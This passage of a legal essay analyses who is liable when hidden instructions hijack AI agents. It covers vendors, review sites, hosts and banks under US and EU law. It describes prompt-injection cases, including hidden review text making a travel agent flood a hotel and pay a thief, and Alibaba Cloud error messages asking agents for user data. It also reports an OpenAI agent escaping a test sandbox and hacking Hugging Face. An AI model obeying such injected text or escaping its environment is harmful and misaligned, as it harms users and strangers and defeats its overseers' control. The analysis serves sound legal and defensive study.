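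In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed millions of Windows computers, and Delta Air Lines canceled about 7,000 flights. Delta sued in Georgia, and in May 2025 the trial judge in *Delta v. CrowdStrike* let it pursue claims for gross negligence and computer trespass, along with a narrowed fraud claim. Delta had alleged that CrowdStrike would have found the error by trying the update on one computer first. This ruling, too, came before any trial, and the case involved no hacker and a customer that had a contract with CrowdStrike. But it suggests how a court might treat a vendor that released a model without running the standard injection tests. The hotel could argue that skipping those tests was careless without having to show that anyone can make a model immune to injection.

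### Three claims against the vendor

The hotel and the customer could sue the vendor for negligence, as they could the travel company. They would have to show that the vendor failed to take reasonable care in training, testing or releasing its model. The vendor's conduct is further removed from the harm than the travel company's, and the vendor will argue that the real cause was the travel company's decision to give the agent a card and no request limit. It will have trouble arguing that prompt injection was unforeseeable, because vendors themselves have warned about it.

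The other two claims, defective design and failure to warn, belong to product liability. Many American courts follow the American Law Institute's 1998 Restatement on the subject. Under its test, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risk and leaving that alternative out made the product unsafe. This comparison of risks and alternatives is close to negligence, although lawyers often call product liability strict. Some states, including California, also allow certain claims based on what an ordinary consumer would expect.

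For a product liability claim to succeed, a court must first accept that the agent is a product. Traditionally a product was a physical object, so a vendor that runs a model on its own servers and charges for access can argue that it provides a service. Abungu (2026) writes in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* that courts and policymakers are growing more willing to treat AI systems as products. In one case Abungu cites, *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over a teenager's suicide proceed against the maker of a chatbot app.

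Even if the agent is a product and the hotel can prove its design was defective, product liability in most states would not cover the hotel's lost bookings, and probably not the customer's $4,000. American product liability generally covers injury to people and damage to property other than the product itself, but not purely financial loss. Abungu describes a home agent that switches on a stove at night and burns the sleeping resident. If hidden text in an email had caused that, the resident could use every claim described here. Product liability is therefore most useful for injuries that prompt injection is not yet known to have caused.

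### Was a safer design feasible?

Suppose the flood had also destroyed the hotel's server, which would count as property damage. The hotel would then need to identify a better design. A rival's product already on sale is persuasive evidence that one was possible, and the hotel could start with published injection tests, which show large differences between models. The vendor would reply that the rival's training methods are secret, or that its own model is better at other things.

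The hotel would also have to prove that the better design would have prevented this particular attack. In the earlier example, the company's model obeyed 10% of hostile pages and a better one obeyed 1%. If the better model is fooled only by pages that would also fool the first, there is a 90% chance that it would have resisted the page that caused the flood. That satisfies the civil standard of more likely than not. A model that obeyed 8% would have had only a 20% chance of resisting, which is not enough. Under the same assumption, the alternative has to cut the attack's success rate by more than half. Lawyers who still have the hidden text could get better evidence than these averages by running it many times against both models.

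A vendor that sells only a model has a further defense. Under the 1998 Restatement, the maker of a component is liable if the component is defective, or if the maker substantially helped fit it into the finished product and that caused the defect. The missing request limit was a fault in the travel company's software, not in the model. The vendor could therefore accept that the agent was badly designed and still deny responsibility. It would not have this defense if it sold a complete shopping agent with its own browser and payment tool.

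Failure to warn looks like the weakest of the three claims. A product can be defective if its maker leaves out reasonable instructions or warnings, but vendors have said repeatedly that nobody can make a model immune to prompt injection, so the travel company would struggle to claim it didn't know. The claim would be stronger if the vendor had hidden a specific weakness it knew about, such as a new model resisting injections less well than the one it replaced. In the ASUS case, by contrast, customers who relied on the company's update tool had no reason to suspect a problem.

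The warning to the travel company also did not protect the hotel, which never saw it and could not have acted on it. Under the Restatement, a warning does not generally excuse a maker that could reasonably have adopted a safer design. If it did, makers could avoid most claims by third parties just by including a warning.

### How far should negligence stretch?

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main basis for claims against the makers of foundation models, the general-purpose models behind most current AI agents. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to product liability or vicarious liability because it is flexible enough for models that do so many things and reach users in so many ways. Negligence also takes account of the benefits that a risky activity brings to people who don't pay for it.

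But Ramakrishnan proposes two changes to negligence law. First, courts would extend the vendor's duty to economic and emotional injuries when a model behaves much as a human wrongdoer would. Second, they would adopt a malfunction doctrine like the one in product liability. A claimant could go to a jury without further evidence that the vendor had been careless if the model did something closely resembling a crime or an intentional tort, or plainly failed to perform as safely as people may legitimately expect.

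These changes would remove the hotel's two worst problems, the economic loss rule and the difficulty of proving what went wrong inside the vendor's company. Flooding a booking system until it fails looks like a denial-of-service attack, which is a crime. The vendor would answer that the thief was the criminal, and that the model's behavior resembles a blunder, because a human clerk who sent the requests believing they were routine would have committed no crime. The hotel could then rely on the other part of the malfunction doctrine, since people may legitimately expect a travel agent program not to take orders from a reviewer. That would let a jury decide whether the vendor was careless, but the wider duty for economic loss appears to depend on the model's behavior resembling wrongdoing.

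Abungu addresses a different defense, that nobody could have foreseen what an autonomous agent would do. The vendor will describe the exact sequence of events and call it a freak accident, while the claimant will describe the risk in general terms. Abungu argues that developers should not benefit from this defense, because their own decisions to put performance ahead of predictability helped make the system opaque. Where a state makes foreseeability part of the duty of care, Abungu says courts should consider broad categories of risk and accept that agents may foreseeably injure people through malfunction, misalignment or misuse. Courts would then examine the facts more closely when they decide breach and causation.

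Other scholars would reach much the same result at another point in the analysis. Abungu reports that the law professor Gabriel Weil would use a broad idea of foreseeability to decide whether the harm was too remote, and that Herbosch thinks it is enough that a reasonable developer would have foreseen the category of harm. Abungu limits the proposal to personal injury, so it wouldn't help the hotel directly. But the hotel needs it less than most claimants do, because a vendor that has built an automated attacker to hijack its own agent has foreseen the hijacking and can dispute only whether it foresaw the flood.

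It may be a mistake to apply a single rule to all of these cases. Abraham and Sharkey argue in *Untangling AI Liability* that courts should apply negligence to some uses of AI and some harms, and product liability or strict liability to others, and that legislatures should write special rules where those don't work. They acknowledge that tort law has historically moved the other way, toward one general standard of care. They are less worried about how hard it is to see inside a model, because courts can decide whether the defendant's conduct was reasonable or its design defective without knowing how the model reached a decision.

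This approach fits prompt injection well because the same hidden sentence can make an agent burn down a house, empty an account or crash a stranger's website. The drawback is that vendors and insurers would have to predict which rule applied to a model that can do all three.

### Should the vendor pay even if it was careful?

In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence is adequate when reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk to outsiders. The alternative is to make the vendor strictly liable for the harm its hijacked model causes.

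The best argument for strict liability is that it gives the vendor its own reasons to look for precautions that a court would never hear about. In the earlier example, expected losses of $18,800 a year remained after the travel company introduced confirmations. Suppose that 1,000 similar companies use the same model, so that the remaining losses total $18.8 million a year, and that an extra $5 million a year of research would halve them. The research would save $9.4 million a year, so it is plainly worth doing. Under negligence, a small hotel would have to discover that this research was possible and prove what it would have achieved.

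Strict liability would also give the vendor, like an employer liable for its clerks, a reason to consider whether agents with payment powers are worth having at all. The vendor would raise its price to cover the remaining losses, and businesses that gain little from such an agent would stop using it.

But if the vendor always paid, the travel company would have less reason to spend $5,000 on a request limit, which in the example prevented nearly all of the hotel's losses. The vendor could require limits in its contracts or charge careless customers more, but it would have to monitor thousands of customers. Vendors also don't collect all the benefits their models bring to the public, so making them pay for all the harm could discourage useful products. Ramakrishnan takes that objection seriously.

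The argument also faces an obstacle under current American law. Courts impose strict liability on abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. The Restatement (Third) of Torts defines these as activities that are not in common use and that create a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. Prompt injection remains a risk even with reasonable care, but agents that plan trips are becoming common, and the harm they threaten is mostly financial. Ramakrishnan cites the law professor Renee Henson, who defends strict liability for catastrophic harm from AI, where it is much more plausible than for a stolen hotel deposit.

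The law professor Ryan Calo, quoted in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, thinks courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if they regard AI as socially useful. Claimants would then have to show carelessness in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards. Calo accepts that carelessness is harder to prove while standards are still developing, but says negligence law has already pushed companies toward better computer security. His prediction seems right, because a judge who can blame a missing safeguard has little need to create a new category of strict liability, and judges will have the least sympathy for claimants when no safeguard was missing.

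Anat Lior, another law professor, told Axios that proving fault may be easier than it sounds. If a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can infer that something was wrong without examining its software. The comparison is less convincing for an injected agent, because its maker can point to an attacker who deliberately gave it the harmful instruction. Lior thinks the leading AI companies are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, and that deployers should share it when their choices contributed to the harm.

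Any form of liability could harm research. Ramakrishnan warns that the prospect of lawsuits may discourage developers from investigating and disclosing the risks of their models, although the public depends on them to do so. The test results that help the hotel's lawyers are available because vendors chose to publish them. Strict liability might discourage this research less than negligence would, since a vendor that must pay either way gains less from not knowing the risks. Ramakrishnan concludes that tort law is not enough on its own and that governments or independent experts need powers to check vendors' safety work before anyone is hurt.

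### The European Union's new product liability rules

The EU has settled some of these questions through legislation. Its new Product Liability Directive replaces rules from 1985 and applies to products that reach the market from December 9, 2026. Axios expects the directive to make it easier to get compensation for harm from defective AI software. Member states have to write it into their own law. Older products remain under the old rules, but a vendor that releases a new model every few months will soon have few products still covered by those rules.

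The directive makes clear that software is a product, whether it comes on a device or through a cloud service, and that the developer of an AI system is a manufacturer. The main exception is free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. The maker of a defective component can be liable along with the maker of the finished product, so a model vendor could not avoid a claim just because another company built the agent.

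A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. In deciding this, courts must consider the product's foreseeable use, its ability to keep learning and any cybersecurity requirements relevant to safety. The injured person does not have to prove carelessness. A vendor would argue that nobody is entitled to expect complete resistance to prompt injection, because the industry has often said that such resistance does not exist. A court might accept this argument for a research tool but not for an agent advertised as able to handle a family's finances.

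Vendors would get little help from the directive's defense for scientific uncertainty, which member states may leave out of their own law. It protects a manufacturer if the state of knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Prompt injection is well known, and the defense does not cover a known defect just because nobody can fix it. In 1995 Germany's Federal Court of Justice applied the older version of this defense to a reusable bottle that had exploded because of a fine crack. The court refused to excuse the drinks company, because the danger was known even though nobody could detect every crack.

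The thief's involvement would not reduce the vendor's liability either, because article 13 rules out a reduction on the ground that a third party's act also contributed to the damage. The directive's introductory text gives the exploitation of a cybersecurity weakness as an example. In American law, by contrast, a defendant can still argue that the crime was a superseding cause. Under the directive, judges can also order a manufacturer to disclose evidence once a claim is plausible. They can presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely.

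None of this helps the hotel or the customer, because the directive doesn't cover their losses. It compensates individuals, not companies, and only for death, personal injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property other than the product itself, and the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes property used only for professional purposes, data used for professional purposes, and pure economic loss.

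The hotel therefore gets nothing, whether it is a company or a family business, because it lost only bookings. The customer's $4,000 is probably pure economic loss too. If the hidden text had made a personal agent delete the customer's family photographs, the customer could claim the cost of restoring them. The directive helps claimants on proof and fault, but it doesn't cover the theft that real attackers have been attempting.

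Anyone the EU's new Product Liability Directive does not cover has to rely on national law. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims over AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. Britain still uses the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which is based on the older European rules and does not clearly cover software supplied on its own.

The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU regulation on the security of hardware and software, imposes duties before anyone has suffered harm. As adopted in 2024, it requires manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities from September 11, 2026, with a first warning to the authorities within 24 hours. Most of the other duties begin on December 11, 2027, including assessing security risks, shipping products with secure default settings, and providing security updates for a support period that is normally at least five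 years. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

A product must reach the market without known exploitable vulnerabilities. This requirement depends on the manufacturer's risk assessment, and regulators are unlikely to use it to ban every agent that reads strangers' text, although a strict reading would seem to do so. Vendors can more realistically meet the duties to limit the ways an attacker can get in and to reduce the effects of an incident. Both duties match the advice to restrict what an agent can do.

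The regulation can support a claim under the directive, though it does not give victims a new right to damages. If a product does not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred, a court must presume that the product was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. The regulation covers software that customers install and the remote processing the software depends on, but it may not cover a service that customers use only through a website.

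### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

The best-known American lawsuit over an agent's conduct, California's suit against OpenAI, does not involve prompt injection. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI had escaped from an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, using stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the AI did this on its own, without instructions planted by an outsider.

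Hugging Face's chief executive said he had no plans to sue, according to Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*. But a nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI in a California state court on September 29. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that LASST wants an injunction against further unauthorized access. LASST says that responding to the incident diverted its work and resources, and it relies on California's laws against unfair competition and computer crime.

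To win its computer crime claim, LASST must prove that OpenAI "knowingly" accessed Hugging Face's systems or caused the access. LASST alleges that OpenAI's staff knew or deliberately avoided knowing, because the company had switched off safeguards against hacking and given its agents tasks they could not solve as intended. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports an allegation that hundreds of agents were involved. LASST cites California's AB 316 to stop OpenAI from blaming the agents. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit", according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

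California's attorney general brought a separate suit on November 16, accusing OpenAI of developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (*It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The state argues that this misled the public and amounts to a public nuisance, and it wants a court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI told Boone that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it had strengthened its safeguards since the incident.

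These suits avoid the hardest parts of the hotel's claim. OpenAI both made and ran the agents, so it has no deployer to blame, and there was no thief whose crime could count as a superseding cause. A vendor whose customer's agent obeyed a hostile web page can make both arguments. It also lacks the knowledge that California's computer crime law requires, because it knows that a small share of injections will succeed somewhere, but not that an agent is breaking into a particular company.

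The attorney general's theory could be easier to apply to AI agents. A public nuisance claim is about a danger to the public, so the state would not need a contract with the vendor or a victim whose losses the law compensates. If a vendor kept selling a model that criminals regularly used to attack strangers, a state could ask a court to order better safeguards, though the hotel would still not get its $90,000. Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI is an open legal question, according to *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026).

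### Bills in Congress

Congress could settle some of this. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products and allow liability claims against companies whose systems cause harm. *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025), from Hawley's office, compares a harmful AI system to a toy car that breaks and injures a child. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that in the fall of 2026, after the Hugging Face incident, several senators from both parties called for makers and users of advanced models to face civil and criminal liability when somebody misuses the models.

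Neither proposal had led to a federal liability law when Axios reviewed the subject in 2026. The main AI statute Congress had passed by then was the Take It Down Act, which deals with intimate images shared without consent.

Classifying AI systems as products would help someone burned by a hijacked stove, who would no longer have to argue that software qualifies as a product. For the hotel, the definition of harm would matter far more, because a law that kept the traditional exclusion of financial loss would not improve its position. The senators' later proposal could reach further, because "misuse" fairly describes what the thief did to the model. But that proposal would apply to users as well as makers, so the customer might also be liable under it, as under Khanna's proposed amendment to the CFAA.

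## Does the site that carried the injected text owe anything?

The thief's instructions reached the travel agent through a review website. The website stored them, delivered them to the agent and could have deleted them, so the hotel and the customer may want to sue it too, even though it didn't write them. A site's liability depends mainly on how the text got there. The site may have written it, let a stranger post it, or lost control of its pages to a hacker. It may also be a marketplace for agent add-ons, one of which contains the text. American law gives the most protection to sites that merely let a stranger post, which weakens the hotel's claim.

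### Alibaba Cloud's instructions to its customers' agents

On the night before December 1, 2026, a developer was using an AI agent to look up storage, databases and bills at Alibaba Cloud, a Chinese cloud computing provider. The agent ran its queries through the company's official command-line tool, a program that takes typed commands. After about an hour, some queries began to return a 7,153-byte block of English text, according to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026). The text was addressed to the agent and read in part, "The analysis proxy requires a client attestation payload."

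The injected text asked for the computer's login name, the email address in the developer's code-tracking software, the public IP address, and details of any cloud server the agent was running on. It also asked for the agent's name and model, the address of the project's code repository, and the agent's task, instructions and available tools. The developer's queries required none of this. Cornelißen (2026), in *Alibaba-CLI schickte Agenten Prompt Injection*, adds that the text said agents would be refused if they did not comply and given a code to unlock further requests if they did. The agent was told to send its reply to an address on Alibaba's domain, so a rule allowing it to contact only Alibaba would not have prevented the leak.

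The instructions came in error messages rather than on a web page, but an agent reads both the same way. The developer found that the connection used Alibaba's genuine certificate, and that the text appeared only when a request included the tool's exact identifying string. The developer ran these tests on only one machine, and another forum user could not reproduce the result, but Alibaba Cloud then confirmed that it had sent the text.

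The company said in a statement on December 2 that frequent calls through an AI agent had triggered a defense against abuse. It said it had wanted to distinguish suspicious automation from ordinary use and would use the answers only for security. It also said that in future it would act only on conclusive evidence of malicious use, and that "countermeasure information will no longer ...". The company did not explain why a single request triggered a defense against frequent ones, and it has not confirmed that the change is in place.

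The developer's agent sent nothing, and there is no evidence that any other agent did. About forty minutes before the errors began, the security researcher James Kettle published what Cornelißen describes as the same text, which a website had fed to an AI testing tool. Nobody has confirmed that the publication and the errors are connected.

### May a site use hidden text to keep agents out?

Site owners have reasons to want AI agents off their sites. *AI Agents Linked to Tencent Cloud Probed Alibaba's Amap, Researchers Say* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports more than 2,600 attempts by AI agents on Alibaba's map service. The law may not help owners much, because the Ninth Circuit's decision for Perplexity makes it harder to use the CFAA against the maker of an agent that works inside a customer's browser. Owners who can't get an injunction will be tempted to resort to self-help.

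A hidden line telling agents to leave is probably lawful in most cases. It works like a "no entry" sign, and the user loses little more than an unfinished task. But the right to exclude visitors does not include a right to harm them. In *Katko v. Briney* (1971), the Iowa Supreme Court upheld damages for a thief wounded by a shotgun trap in an empty farmhouse, because owners may not use that kind of force merely to protect property. Hidden text that makes an agent delete its user's files is much less serious than a shotgun, but it also does far more than keep the agent out.

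Alibaba Cloud's text went beyond exclusion by asking agents for identifying information. A cloud provider may ask its customers to identify themselves, and the company could have shown the developer a form. Instead it asked the agent, bypassing the person entitled to refuse. If an agent had answered, a prosecutor could have argued that the company used it as an innocent instrument to obtain information from someone else's computer. The company would reply that it had entered nobody's computer and had only sent directions, which did not count as access in the Perplexity case. In Europe, it would also have to justify collecting names and email addresses, which are personal data, without telling the people concerned.

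The company's own documents would be awkward for it in court. Alibaba Cloud's *Prompt injection prevention* describes prompt injection as an attack and offers customers a filter against it. The definition refers to a "malicious user", so the company could argue that its purpose was different. It could also point to Alibaba Cloud's *AgentBay Security Whitepaper*, which tells customers of another product to build their own defenses against prompt injection. That warning might reduce what the company owed a careless customer, but warning people about an attack does not normally excuse carrying one out.

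### Section 230 and a stranger's review

The review website has a much better defense. In 1996 Congress passed Section 230 (*Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*), which forbids courts to treat a provider or user of an "interactive computer service" as the publisher or speaker of information someone else provided. It also overrides inconsistent state law, including negligence law.

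To use this defense, the website must first show that it provides an interactive computer service. It easily qualifies, because the definition covers practically any service that gives multiple users access to a server.

The website must then show that somebody else provided the information. Anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of information counts as its provider, which is why Section 230 would not protect Alibaba Cloud for its own text. The thief wrote the hotel review, so the website passes this test too. Its protection would be less certain if its AI-generated summary of reviews repeated the thief's instructions, because a court might regard the summary as partly the website's own work.

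Finally, the statute protects the website only if the hotel's claim treats it as a publisher. In the closest precedent, *Green v. America Online* (2003), the Third Circuit rejected an argument very similar to one the hotel could make, that injected text falls outside the statute because it does damage by controlling a machine and not by informing or insulting a reader. Someone in an AOL chat room had sent John Green a "punter", a program that froze his computer. Green put the loss at five hours' work and about $400. He reported the sender to AOL, which asked for evidence, and he alleged that it took no effective action after he supplied more.

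Green argued that "information" means knowledge passed between people, not an unseen signal that halts a computer. The court disagreed, noting that a dictionary definition includes signals. It held that monitoring, screening and deleting content are a publisher's work, so Section 230 barred the claim that AOL had done them carelessly. Green also relied on AOL's rules for members, but the contract disclaimed responsibility for what other people posted.

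An English sentence in a hotel review is more obviously "information" than the punter in *Green* was, so the hotel would have to persuade a court that *Green* was wrong. It could argue that Green had no lawyer and that the decision does not bind courts in other regions. But *Green* rests on *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), which Holmes calls influential in *Section 230*. *Zeran* held that a service keeps its protection even after someone has complained, because a host that was liable after every complaint would delete lawful posts to be safe. The hotel would therefore probably lose even if it had emailed the website a copy of the hidden passage and received no reply for a month.

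Section 230 has an exception for federal criminal law, so prosecutors could charge a website that knowingly helped the thief. Courts have generally not let private claimants use that exception.

The travel company might try the same defense, since the statute protects "users" as well as providers, and its definitions include software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content". The company could argue that it only used the review website and that the thief supplied the information. This argument should fail against the hotel, which is complaining about the requests the company's agent sent, not accusing the company of publishing a review.

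Section 230 has become less useful to websites at the start of a lawsuit. On August 10, 2026, the Ninth Circuit held in *California v. Meta* that it is a defense to liability, not an immunity from suit. *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* (Cope, 2026) explains that a website therefore can't immediately appeal a trial judge's refusal to apply Section 230. *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the ruling let 2,400 lawsuits over social media addiction continue but did not decide how Section 230 applies to them.

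Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) treats early dismissal as the whole point of Section 230. The headline overstates the change a little, because judges can still dismiss a case at the outset. But a small review website that lost its motion to dismiss might find it cheaper to settle with the hotel that sued it than to pay lawyers until trial.

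### Blaming the site's design

A claimant can try to avoid Section 230 by blaming something the site built. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), parents sued the maker of Snapchat after a fatal car crash, alleging that the app's filter displaying the user's speed encouraged reckless driving. The Ninth Circuit allowed the claim because Snap's duty to design a reasonably safe product had nothing to do with publishing other people's content.

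The hotel could model a claim on this. The thief could hide the passage off the edge of the screen only because the website let reviewers control how their text appeared. The website could have removed that option for everyone without reading any reviews. This seems to be the hotel's best argument, but *Lemmon* was an easier case. The speed filter was dangerous even if no user ever posted a message, whereas invisible formatting did no harm until the thief used it to hide instructions. Meta has made a similar point about a Los Angeles verdict against it and Google for harming a young woman's mental health. Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict* reports Meta's argument that she was addicted to other people's content and not to the platforms themselves.

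*Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) offers another way around Section 230. A ten-year-old girl died after copying a "blackout challenge" in a video that TikTok's algorithm had recommended to her. The Third Circuit, which had decided *Green*, held that the recommendation was TikTok's own speech and that Section 230 did not protect it. The court suggested that the result might have been different if she had found the video by searching. The travel agent went looking for hotel reviews, so *Anderson* would help the hotel only if the website had promoted the review containing the injected text, for example by featuring it at the top of the page. Courts elsewhere may not follow the decision. In *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), the Fourth Circuit held that Section 230 barred claims over the way Facebook's algorithm arranged other people's posts.

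Getting past Section 230 would only return the hotel to ordinary negligence law, with the same obstacles of duty and economic loss.

### Europe's rule on notice

The EU's Digital Services Act puts more conditions on a host's protection. Under Article 6, a host is not liable for material its users store as long as it does not know the material is illegal. If someone claims damages, the host must also have been unaware of facts that make the illegality apparent. Once it knows, it must act quickly to remove the material or block access to it. It has no general duty to monitor its users. Britain kept the older European rules for hosts, which work in much the same way.

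So the unanswered email would probably make no difference in the United States, but a European website could lose its protection over it. The email would have to be precise, though. Under Article 16, a notice counts as knowledge if a careful host could see from it, without a detailed legal examination, that the content is illegal. A moderator who opened the review in a browser would see nothing wrong, so the hotel should send the hidden passage and show where it is in the page's code.

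Even then, the rule would do little for the first victims. The agent paid the thief before anyone knew about the text, and deleting the review would not stop an agent that had already read it. Notifying the site mainly protects people whose agents would have read the page later. A website that loses its protection is not liable for that reason alone, because the claim must usually come from national law. In Germany, for example, the main negligence provision does not cover purely financial loss.

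### Hacked sites

Suppose instead that the thief had hacked a hotel guide's website and added the passage to one of its pages. The site's owner would be in much the same position as the owner of a computer in a botnet. Criminals already use hacked sites to spread malware. In *Chasing a ClickFix Campaign From One Domain to a macOS Stealer*, Helme (2026) traced an attack in which hacked WordPress sites showed visitors a fake test to prove they were human, which led to software that steals cryptocurrency. In the Gootloader operation, the government cleaned up servers like these and announced no penalties for their owners.

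But in a civil suit, the owner of a hacked site could be worse off than the owner of a hijacked webcam, because one webcam makes almost no difference to a botnet attack, while one hacked page can supply the entire injection. The flaws that let hackers into websites also often have patches, so a claimant could make the usual argument that the owner should have installed them. That argument is not available against the travel company.

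The owner might also have a weaker Section 230 defense than the owner of a site that let the thief post a review. In *Batzel v. Smith* (2003), the Ninth Circuit limited the protection to material that a reasonable person would think its author had provided for publication online. A hacker who alters a page is not providing anything for publication, and a claim that the owner left the server open is about security rather than editing. This reasoning would give the victim of a break-in less protection than a business that accepts anonymous posts, an odd result that a court might avoid by reading the statute's words more literally.

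A site owner could at least argue that the text was hard to notice. Willison (2026) describes a demonstration in which a page showed its instructions only to visitors that identified themselves as Anthropic's Claude. The researchers got the user's name, home city and employer before Anthropic fixed the flaw. If someone altered an owner's page in this way, the owner would not see the instructions in an ordinary browser, but might find the change by comparing the files on the server with a clean copy.

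### Marketplaces for agent add-ons

An add-on for an agent may consist largely of written instructions for a task. The agent is supposed to follow them, so a malicious add-on does not have to disguise its instructions as data. A marketplace that distributes a malicious add-on seems more responsible for the damage than a review website that carries injected text, especially if the marketplace inspects add-ons or takes a share of the price.

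American courts have nevertheless protected app stores. In *Diep v. Apple* (2024), users had downloaded an app from Apple's App Store that posed as a cryptocurrency wallet and stole their coins. The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 barred the claims that Apple should have kept the app out or removed it, because those are a publisher's decisions. Section 230 did not bar the claims over Apple's own statements about the store's safety and trustworthiness, but those claims failed because the users had not described the alleged deception in enough detail. The decision is unpublished and doesn't bind later panels, but it shows that a better-prepared claimant would begin with the store's own statements.

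Marketplaces for add-ons make such statements too. In March 2026, Gen Agent Trust Hub's audit *alibabacloud-cli-guidance* (2026) passed an add-on for Alibaba Cloud's command-line tool and rated its risk "SAFE". It also warned that responses from Alibaba Cloud could carry prompt injections, and the developer's agent received one that way eight months later. A customer who relied on the label alone could argue that the auditor had misled them, but the auditor would point to the warning below it. If an agent had selected the add-on by itself, the customer would also have trouble showing that any person had relied on the label.

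### Those who carry botnet traffic

The law is much harsher on a host that knows whom it is serving. In June 2009 the FTC got a federal court in California to disconnect Pricewert, a company that hosted websites and servers under names including 3FN. According to the FTC, Pricewert advertised on criminals' forums, ignored requests to remove harmful material or moved it to other addresses, and hosted servers that controlled thousands of malicious programs. In logged messages, senior staff discussed with customers how to set up botnets. In 2010 the court closed the business permanently and ordered it to give up about $1.08 million.

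The FTC relied on its power over unfair practices and accused Pricewert of taking part in its customers' schemes, which is very different from failing to notice injected text in a hotel review. A forum that let criminals trade injections, or kept restoring poisoned pages after complaints, would be more like Pricewert. The case shows that the FTC can act against such a host without finding the thieves, but it did not give victims a right to damages.

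Chandler would go further and let botnet victims sue internet providers that were merely careless. Besides disconnecting infected machines, providers could require subscribers to install security updates and scan their computers for known infections. Some providers already had a reason to act, because spam-blocking services sometimes cut off a provider's innocent subscribers along with the infected ones. She admits that giving providers this much control over people's computers would have drawbacks.

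Her proposal concerns Canadian law and would meet more resistance in the United States. Section 230 expressly covers services that provide access to the internet, and if a punter is "information", a provider will argue that attack traffic is too. The Supreme Court's 2026 decision in *Cox v. Sony* also favors providers. Cox, a broadband provider, had appealed against its liability for subscribers' copyright infringement, and Techdirt's *With Cox V. Sony The Supreme Court Provides Yet Another Internet-Protecting Decision* (2026) welcomed the result. Copyright has its own rules, so the decision does not settle a negligence claim.

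The case for making internet providers liable is also weaker for injected agents than for botnets. A provider might notice the flood of requests to the hotel, but not the hidden text, which normally travels encrypted. The travel company and the vendor can see both what the agent read and what it did next.

### The review website's position

In the example, the review website would probably owe the hotel and the customer nothing in the United States, and nothing in the EU until someone told it about the passage.

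This is hard to defend on economic grounds. Suppose it cost the website $2,000 a year to strip invisible text from reviews. Using the earlier figure of $94,000 for each successful attack, the filtering would pay for itself if it prevented one attack every 47 years. The usual worry about making hosts liable, that they would delete lawful speech, hardly applies to text that no human visitor can see. A narrow duty to remove such text would barely change the rule in *Zeran*, though it would not stop a thief who put the instructions in visible text. Congress could create this duty more safely than a judge, who would have to work around a statute that makes no exception for it.

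The website may be more useful to the victims as a source of evidence than as a defendant. Section 230 does not prevent them from suing the unknown reviewer and asking the court to order the website to hand over its records. These might include an email address, login times and the original text of the review. The hotel should ask the website to preserve the records immediately, before a moderator deletes them along with the review.

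## When does the loss fall on the user?

The customer in the travel example could lose the $4,000 that the thief took from their card, and the hotel could ask them to contribute to its $90,000 loss. The travel company may owe the customer the $4,000, but most people would call their bank first, because a bank can refund the money without a lawsuit. Whether the bank must refund it depends on rules that courts have mostly applied in cases where thieves took over a customer's computer or login and sent payment orders in the customer's name. Those rules are much harsher on businesses than on consumers.

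### Thieves with a business customer's login

Suppose a small building firm uses an agent to read suppliers' invoices and pay them from its bank account. Hidden text in one invoice makes the agent send $40,000 to a thief. In the United States, Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that the states have enacted, governs most electronic transfers from business accounts. The bank ordinarily bears the loss from an order its customer did not authorize, but it can shift that loss to the customer in two ways.

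A bank has two ways to make a customer bear the loss from a disputed payment order. It can prove that the customer authorized the order or is bound by it under agency law. This seldom works against the victim of a stolen password, because the bank saw only a message on a screen and can't show who sent it. The bank can instead rely on a security procedure that it and the customer agreed to use for checking orders. If the procedure was commercially reasonable, and the bank followed it and the customer's instructions in good faith, the customer bears the loss even though a thief sent the order. The procedure has to be reasonable for that customer and that bank, but it doesn't have to be the best available.

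In *Patco Constr. Co., Inc. v. People's United Bank* (2012), the First Circuit, the federal appeals court for Maine and nearby states, held that a bank's procedure had failed this test. Over seven days in May 2009, thieves used an employee's password and security answers to take $588,851 from Patco, a small construction company. The bank blocked or recovered $243,407, leaving $345,444 missing.

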